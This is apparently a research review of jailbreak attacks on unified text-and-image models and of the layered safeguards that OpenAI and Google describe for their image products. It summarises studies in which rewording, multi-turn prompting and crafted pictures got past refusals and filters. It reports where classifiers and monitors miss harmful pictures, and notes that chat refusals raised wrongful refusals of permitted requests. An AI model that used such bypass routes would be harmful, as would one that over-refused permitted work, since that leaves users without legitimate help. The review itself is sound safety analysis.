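A false story may do more damage if a forged document accompanies it. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out to test this kind of combined harm in *UnifiedAttack*. Their benchmark contains 495 requests, 403 from an existing dataset and 92 new ones for disinformation. They used a language model to select requests where a picture was likely to make the result more harmful.

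| Model | Direct request | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 88.9% |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 80.4% |

BAGEL was the least safe model before the attack and changed the least under it. The commercial models refused or avoided far more of the direct requests, so the attack had more protection to defeat.

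These figures don't measure how much harm comes from combining text and pictures. GPT-4o-mini rated each complete answer from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. Luo and colleagues report neither separate scores for the text and the picture nor a human check of the ratings. If h is the harm score, the added harm could be defined as

gain = h(text and picture) − max[h(text), h(picture)]

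If the text alone scores 6, the picture alone scores 2 and the two together score 6, the attack succeeds but the gain is zero, because the text accounts for all the harm. If the separate scores are 3 and 2 and the combined score is 7, the gain is 4. Both cases would count equally toward the published success rate.

The results also provide little evidence about shared weights. Luo and colleagues define their targets as a language generator that writes a description and a visual decoder that draws it. A chatbot connected to a separate image generator would fit that definition.

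### The same meaning, a different decision

Xu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 may block a message but draw another with the same meaning. They collected 300 requests for signs with harmful messages that the system had failed to draw. On a second attempt, it returned pictures for 16.3 per cent of the original messages and 43.3 per cent of the equivalent ones. An AI judge classified 15.3 and 41.3 per cent of the requests, respectively, as producing a picture that endorsed the original claim.

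The researchers chose these requests because the original wording had failed, which biases the comparison towards the alternative wording. Random samples give a fairer comparison. On 100 requests from the same dataset, gpt-image-2 returned pictures for 78 per cent with the original wording and 91 per cent with the alternative wording. On 100 hateful statements, the rates were 6 and 11 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

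Three other generators received the same hateful statements. The rate rose from 53 to 81 per cent for Ideogram 4.5 and from 19 to 29 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Seedream 5.0 Pro drew nearly all of them in either form, so it had little blocking to bypass.

Xu and colleagues can't tell whether a filter on the request, a check on the finished image or the model itself blocked a message. They found a similar mismatch between meaning and refusal in a language model writing only text, so the problem doesn't require image generation.

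*PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that a simple change of wording gets past the safeguards of GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and SDXL. SDXL is a diffusion model that can't write text, so this weakness doesn't depend on unification. Text safeguards are also known to be sensitive to wording, though the consequences of a failure may be worse with images. *PAST2HARM* argues that image generation poses a fundamentally different threat because a convincing fake picture can do more damage than a written description.

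### Whether there was a safeguard to defeat

A successful attack reveals most about a safeguard when the model can produce the harmful output but normally refuses to. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built the test in *Beyond Visual Safety* from 110 image requests that GPT-5 always refused when asked directly. Their attack succeeded on 98.2 per cent of the requests, while two earlier methods succeeded on 1.8 and 3.6 per cent.

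They also found that GPT-5 would draw some kinds of violent and discriminatory pictures without any attack. Earlier studies had included such content in their tests, which made their attacks look more effective than they were. Yu and colleagues checked the direct requests only on GPT-5, so the attack's 95.5 per cent success rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash may also overstate its effectiveness.

An older experiment on Meta's Chameleon also began with a working safeguard. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether specially made input pictures could make the model write harmful answers. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 71.3 per cent. Pictures therefore gave attackers another way past the safeguard, but a text-only attack was almost as effective, at 63.8 per cent. The 71.3 per cent came from a modified copy of the model, and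 the rate fell to 47.5 per cent with the ordinary tokenizer.

Rando and colleagues then applied a defence called Circuit Breakers, which changes a model's internal representations so that harmful answers break down. Although they trained the defence only on text, it reduced the success rate of that picture attack from 71.3 per cent to zero. This suggests that safety training can transfer from text inputs to picture inputs in a model with shared tokens. However, the defence often made the model produce gibberish, and the test didn't involve generating pictures.

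An unsafe answer may not give attackers what they wanted. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Plot Twist*, attacked BAGEL, Janus-Pro and two Gemini models, and separately counted the answers that were both unsafe and relevant to the original request. On AdvBench, 88.3 per cent of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced unsafe text, but only 42.0 per cent produced text that was also relevant. For Janus-Pro, the figures were 94.6 and 72.6 per cent.

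Even the baseline success rates are uncertain. Guo and colleagues found that 12.9 per cent of direct AdvBench requests succeeded on Janus-Pro, while Wang and Huang measured 35.8 per cent. The two teams used different versions of the same family of safety classifiers, and their other settings may also have differed. Judging images is also difficult, and one of the image classifiers that Leng and colleagues tested agreed with human labels only 59.0 per cent of the time.

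### Is the coupling itself the weakness?

Wang and Huang believe that harmful signals pass between understanding and generation and grow stronger as they do. Their full attack did work better than the version without a picture. Peng and colleagues also noticed that Tar sometimes produced image tokens during text-only tasks, which they suggest may be a sign of interference between text and image output.

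These may instead be familiar text failures in models with little safety training. Janus-Pro's backbone had none, and BAGEL lost much of the safety training its backbone had. Peng and colleagues found that Janus-Pro was safe on 32.3 per cent of requests where only the input picture was harmful. DeepSeek-VL-Base, which has the same base model but can't generate pictures, was safe on 33.4 per cent. But Janus-Pro was 15 points less safe than DeepSeek-VL-Base when only the question was harmful.

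Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They repeated a shortened version of their attack with the target's own pictures and with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a separate generator.

| Model and collection | Own pictures | Stable Diffusion's pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro, AdvBench | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Janus-Pro, HarmBench | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| BAGEL, AdvBench | 92.3% | 92.5% |
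| BAGEL, HarmBench | 88.8% | 85.0% |

The source of the pictures made little difference. The attack also succeeded 83 to 90 per cent of the time on two vision-language models that can't generate pictures, and about 75 per cent of the time on Janus-Pro with text alone. Guo and colleagues argue that unified models make the attack more practical because one system can do everything, but they don't claim that the weakness is unique to such models.

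They also found that the attack on Janus-Pro worked better over several turns, with a success rate of 94.6 per cent on AdvBench, than in a single turn, with 85.0 per cent. They attribute the difference to the model generating pictures and then interpreting them. But they didn't test the multi-turn attack with pictures from outside the model, and conversations over several turns can weaken the safeguards of text models too.

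The way these attacks work makes a hidden internal channel less likely, because only finished text and pictures pass between understanding and generation in Wang and Huang's experiments. Two identical copies of the model, one for each job, would therefore behave like a single model. Coupling could still matter if training the two abilities together had made the model less cautious, or especially responsive to its own pictures. The results with Stable Diffusion count against the second possibility for harmful text, but Wang and Huang ran no equivalent test for harmful pictures.

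To decide between the two explanations, researchers could compare a unified model with a system made of a separate language model and image generator. Both would need the same backbone, safety training and filters, and similar drawing ability. The researchers would send both systems the same direct requests and the same attacks, and have people judge the results without knowing which system produced them. The effect of coupling would be

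(U_attack − U_direct) − (S_attack − S_direct)

where U and S are the success rates for the unified and separate systems. Suppose the unified model's rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent under attack. If the separate system's rate rises from 10 to 55 per cent, coupling accounts for only 5 points of the increase. If it rises from 10 to 20 per cent, coupling accounts for 40. The test would work only on models that refuse most direct requests for both text and pictures, which BAGEL and Janus-Pro do not.

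## What deployed image and video generators rely on

ChatGPT and Gemini have several safeguards around their image models. Developers describe these safeguards in system cards and model cards, documents about a model and its safety tests that they usually publish at release. The most detailed cards show how much some of the safeguards contribute, but they disclose little about the models themselves.

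### Where a request can be stopped

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how image requests are processed. A chat model reads the request first, and its safety training may lead it to refuse in text. If it accepts, it calls the image generator as a tool, and classifiers check the prompt before generation begins. More classifiers and a monitor, a separate model trained to reason about content rules, then check the finished image and can withhold it.

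For a harmful request, the chance that a harmful picture reaches the user is a product of four probabilities:

P(shown) = P(accepted) × P(prompt passes) × P(harmful picture) × P(picture passes)

Each probability assumes that the request got through the previous stage. Suppose the chat model accepts 40 per cent of harmful requests, the prompt check passes half of those, the generator draws something harmful for 60 per cent of the requests that reach it, and the final check misses a tenth of the harmful pictures. The product then shows a harmful picture for 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.2 per cent of harmful requests, even though the generator is quite unsafe.

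Refusal training affects the first probability, while concept erasure and preference training on pictures affect the third. The other two depend on separate checks, which would work equally well with a generator that had no safety training.

### What the chat model's refusals add

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with and without the chat model's refusals, keeping the other checks on in both cases. The tests used conversations from red teamers (people hired to look for failures), conversations written by an AI, and prompts meant to resemble real use.

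| Test | Unsafe output, checks only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Permitted requests refused, checks only | Permitted requests refused, with chat refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| AI-written conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the red teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe output, but they also more than doubled the share of permitted requests that the system refused. On realistic prompts, the refusals removed only about 4 per cent of the remaining unsafe output.

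These figures measure only what the chat model's refusals add to a system that already has the other checks. If the chat model and the prompt check would both stop a request, the comparison does not count it as a benefit of the refusals. OpenAI did not publish results for chat refusals alone, or for the generator with no safeguards.

### How much the checks overlap

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, shows how much two of the checks overlap. OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged each picture ten times. For each picture the grader found in violation, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check or the image check would have caught it.

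The test produced 3,112 pictures in instant mode and 6,944 in thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web. The thinking mode count is higher because OpenAI ran the same prompts several times. Readers can calculate from the published counts how many violating pictures would have reached users with different safeguards.

| Checks in place | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
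| Neither | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt check only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image check only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught 529 of the 685 violating pictures (77 per cent), but the image check missed only 60 of those 529. Measuring only what the prompt check adds to the image check would therefore make it look weaker than it is by itself. For the same reason, the chat refusals in the 2025 test may look weaker than they are.

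Before either check was applied, thinking mode produced violating pictures less than a third as often as instant mode. OpenAI attributes this to safe completions, a training method it also used for GPT-5. The model learns to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of refusing or complying, so the user of an image product gets a harmless picture rather than a written refusal.

This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's image cards that a safety method from language models reduces harmful pictures. But thinking mode also has reasoning and tools that instant mode lacks, so training may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training examples included requests for pictures. The improvement could also come entirely from the reasoning model rewriting the request in more neutral wording before the generator receives it, as Janus-Pro tended to do in its written plans.

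With both checks in place, the two modes were almost equally safe. The checks missed 12.5 per cent of thinking mode's violating pictures but only 3.9 per cent of instant mode's, perhaps because the training had already stopped thinking mode from producing the most obvious ones. The training would matter much more if an attacker got around both checks, because instant mode would then produce violating pictures about three times as often as thinking mode.

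### Safe pictures and blocked ones

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports outcomes by subject. The table shows some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models the card covers. All the prompts were attempts to produce a forbidden picture.

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
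| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For sexual content, the product relied almost entirely on blocking. For the other subjects, most prompts produced a harmless picture, but the figures don't show why. The model may have learned to avoid the harmful version, misunderstood the prompt, or received a prompt too mild to produce a violation. The same uncertainty affects the benchmark scores of open models, some of which looked safe because they were poor at generating images.

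Some of the blocked prompts may have failed the prompt check before the generator drew anything, so the 89.1 per cent for sexual content doesn't mean that the generator would have drawn sexual pictures that often.

The older ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 1.64 per cent of the same prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the old model and either new one. Neither of the 2026 cards reports how often the system refuses permitted requests, which was the main drawback of chat refusals in 2025.

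OpenAI has also changed what it means by "refusal" in these documents. In 2025, it used the word for the chat model's trained behaviour. In the April 2026 card, "upstream refusals" come from safety classifiers, and in the September card they come from language models that check the request against OpenAI's policies. The chat model may still refuse some requests, but OpenAI does not measure these refusals separately in either of the newer cards.

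### Who refuses, the model or the system?

Researchers outside the companies see only the reply, so Lee and colleagues used it to classify refusals by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in their UniSAFE benchmark. They counted a refusal as model-level if the model wrote that it couldn't help, which they detected by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters. They counted it as system-level if the service returned an error message or nothing.

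All of GPT-5's and Gemini's refusals of image requests came from the system. For text requests, most of Gemini's refusals also came from the system, but most of GPT-5's came from the model.

Lee and colleagues show the refusal rates only in a chart, but their severity ratings allow a rough estimate. A refusal scores 0, a harmless answer 1, and a harmful answer 2 or 3. If R is the average rating and a is the attack success rate, the share of refusals r must satisfy

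1 − R + a ≤ r ≤ 1 − R + 2a

GPT-5 refused between 48 and about 74 per cent of direct requests for pictures. Its average rating of 0.78 and attack success rate of 0.264 imply this range. The upper limit holds because successful attacks cannot also be refusals. The same calculation gives 59 to 65 per cent for text requests. None of the refusals of picture requests were written refusals.

This suggests that learned refusal contributed little to the safety of pictures from these two products, but it doesn't prove that it contributed nothing. A service could convert a model's refusal into an error message, which would then count as system-level. A model that had learned to draw something harmless instead, as in OpenAI's thinking mode, wouldn't count as refusing. According to OpenAI, the chat model can refuse picture requests both in ChatGPT and in the developer interface, so the lack of written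 refusals may depend on how the researchers sent their requests.

Lee and colleagues' results also allow a small test of whether companies whose models produce safer text also produce safer pictures. The table averages attack success rates over their three text tasks and four picture tasks.

| Product | Text output | Picture output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 33.0% | 48.3% |

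GPT-5 was safer than Gemini for both text and pictures, with an attack success rate that was a quarter of Gemini's for text but nearly two-thirds of Gemini's for pictures. Two products are too few to establish a pattern, and Uni-SafeBench found no consistent link between safe text and safe pictures among open models. Even for GPT-5, a low failure rate for text would have been a poor guide to its failure rate for pictures.

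### What Google publishes

Google's model cards give less information about image safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the model called Nano Banana Pro, lists safeguards including filtered training data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and filters in the product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives the same list for a newer model. Both cards report scores for picture quality, including separate scores for infographics and character editing, but neither reports how often the model produces unsafe pictures, with or without any safeguard.

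Both image models are built on general Gemini models, and the base of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is Gemini 3 Flash. The automated safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cover written replies to text and to pictures. If Google published the same kind of score for the pictures that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image generates, readers could compare the image model's safety with its base model's safety in text. They would still need to know which parts of the safety training used pictures, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can train written refusals, picture generation or both.

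Even less information is available about video generators. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the company's recent video model "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". That could describe a single network that reads requests and makes video, or a language model that guides a separate generator. In the second case, text safety training might affect the video only through the conditioning that the language model passes to the generator.

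OpenAI moved one safeguard from video to pictures by adapting a classifier from Sora, its video generator, to identify photographs of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the adapted classifier recognised 97 per cent of the realistic pictures of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as realistic pictures of children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat unclear cases as children. A classifier like this examines only the picture, so it can move between products regardless of how their generators work.

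### Where developers add new rules

When testing reveals a new danger, a developer can retrain the generator or change the checks around it. OpenAI faced this choice before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its testers asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous biological substances. An expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be of some help.

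OpenAI responded by writing a biological safety policy for pictures and using its monitor to check all the generator's inputs and outputs against it. On a test set of 772 pictures, the monitor performed about as well as OpenAI's equivalent checks on text. The company also reviews conversations for repeated misuse and suspends some accounts. The card doesn't mention retraining the generator to avoid pictures that violate the policy.

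Modern generators can draw readable text, so a model trained only to withhold dangerous instructions in its written replies might still put them in a drawing. When OpenAI tested the 2.5 models, it gave them biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, told them to draw their reasoning and answer as a picture, and graded the answer in the picture. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high capability in either field, but the company kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

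OpenAI used another rule for artists' styles, a common target of concept erasure. For GPT-4o's image generator, it added a refusal when users ask for the style of a living artist. At launch, it also barred users from editing realistic pictures of children, but said it would consider allowing safe edits later. A company can relax rules like these without changing the generator, but it would have to change the weights to restore an erased ability.

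OpenAI's and Google's image cards don't list concept erasure or steering vectors among their safeguards, although Google describes its list as incomplete. The companies may use these methods without saying so. However, they need these methods less than developers who release a model's weights, because outsiders can't run the companies' generators without the companies' checks. Erasure also reduced picture quality in several experiments on open models, whereas a check on the finished picture doesn't change the pictures it allows, though it may block some acceptable ones by mistake.

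### What the products reveal about transfer

OpenAI calls GPT-4o's image generator an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT and contrasts it with DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model. That would place the generator closer to Emu3 or Janus-Pro than to Qwen-Image. But OpenAI doesn't say what the image tokens are, whether a second network turns them into pixels, or which weights the chat model and the generator share.

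A sample picture that OpenAI published for GPT-4o's image generator shows whiteboard notes about modelling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer". The advantages listed there include a "unified post-training stack". Developers usually teach a model to refuse during post-training, so this is close to the idea that safety training could cover text and pictures together. However, the picture is there to show that the model can draw text, and the notes don't establish how OpenAI trained it.

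The 2026 cards for OpenAI's image models don't describe the models' architecture. Google's image cards refer readers to the base models' cards and give output limits in tokens, even for images. Those limits don't show how the models generate images, because BAGEL's developers also use "tokens" for pieces of an image produced by removing noise.

As a result, a product's safety record is weak evidence of whether text techniques transferred. Instant mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 broke the rules in 22 per cent of the test pictures, but users would have seen fewer than 1 per cent of them. With good enough checks, a generator without any safety training could look just as safe. A product can also fail even if its model has learned to refuse, for example if the interface sends requests straight to the generator. Even a clear failure, such as gpt-image-2 drawing the reworded messages, may come from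 a check that is separate from the generator.

### Marks on finished pictures

Some safeguards help only after a picture has left the product. ChatGPT Images 2.5 attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and adds an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind's SynthID system. OpenAI uses both to make pictures easier to trace, since metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file. These marks can help expose a fake photograph, but they don't prevent anyone from making one, and they do little for a person whose likeness appears in an abusive picture everyone knows is fake.
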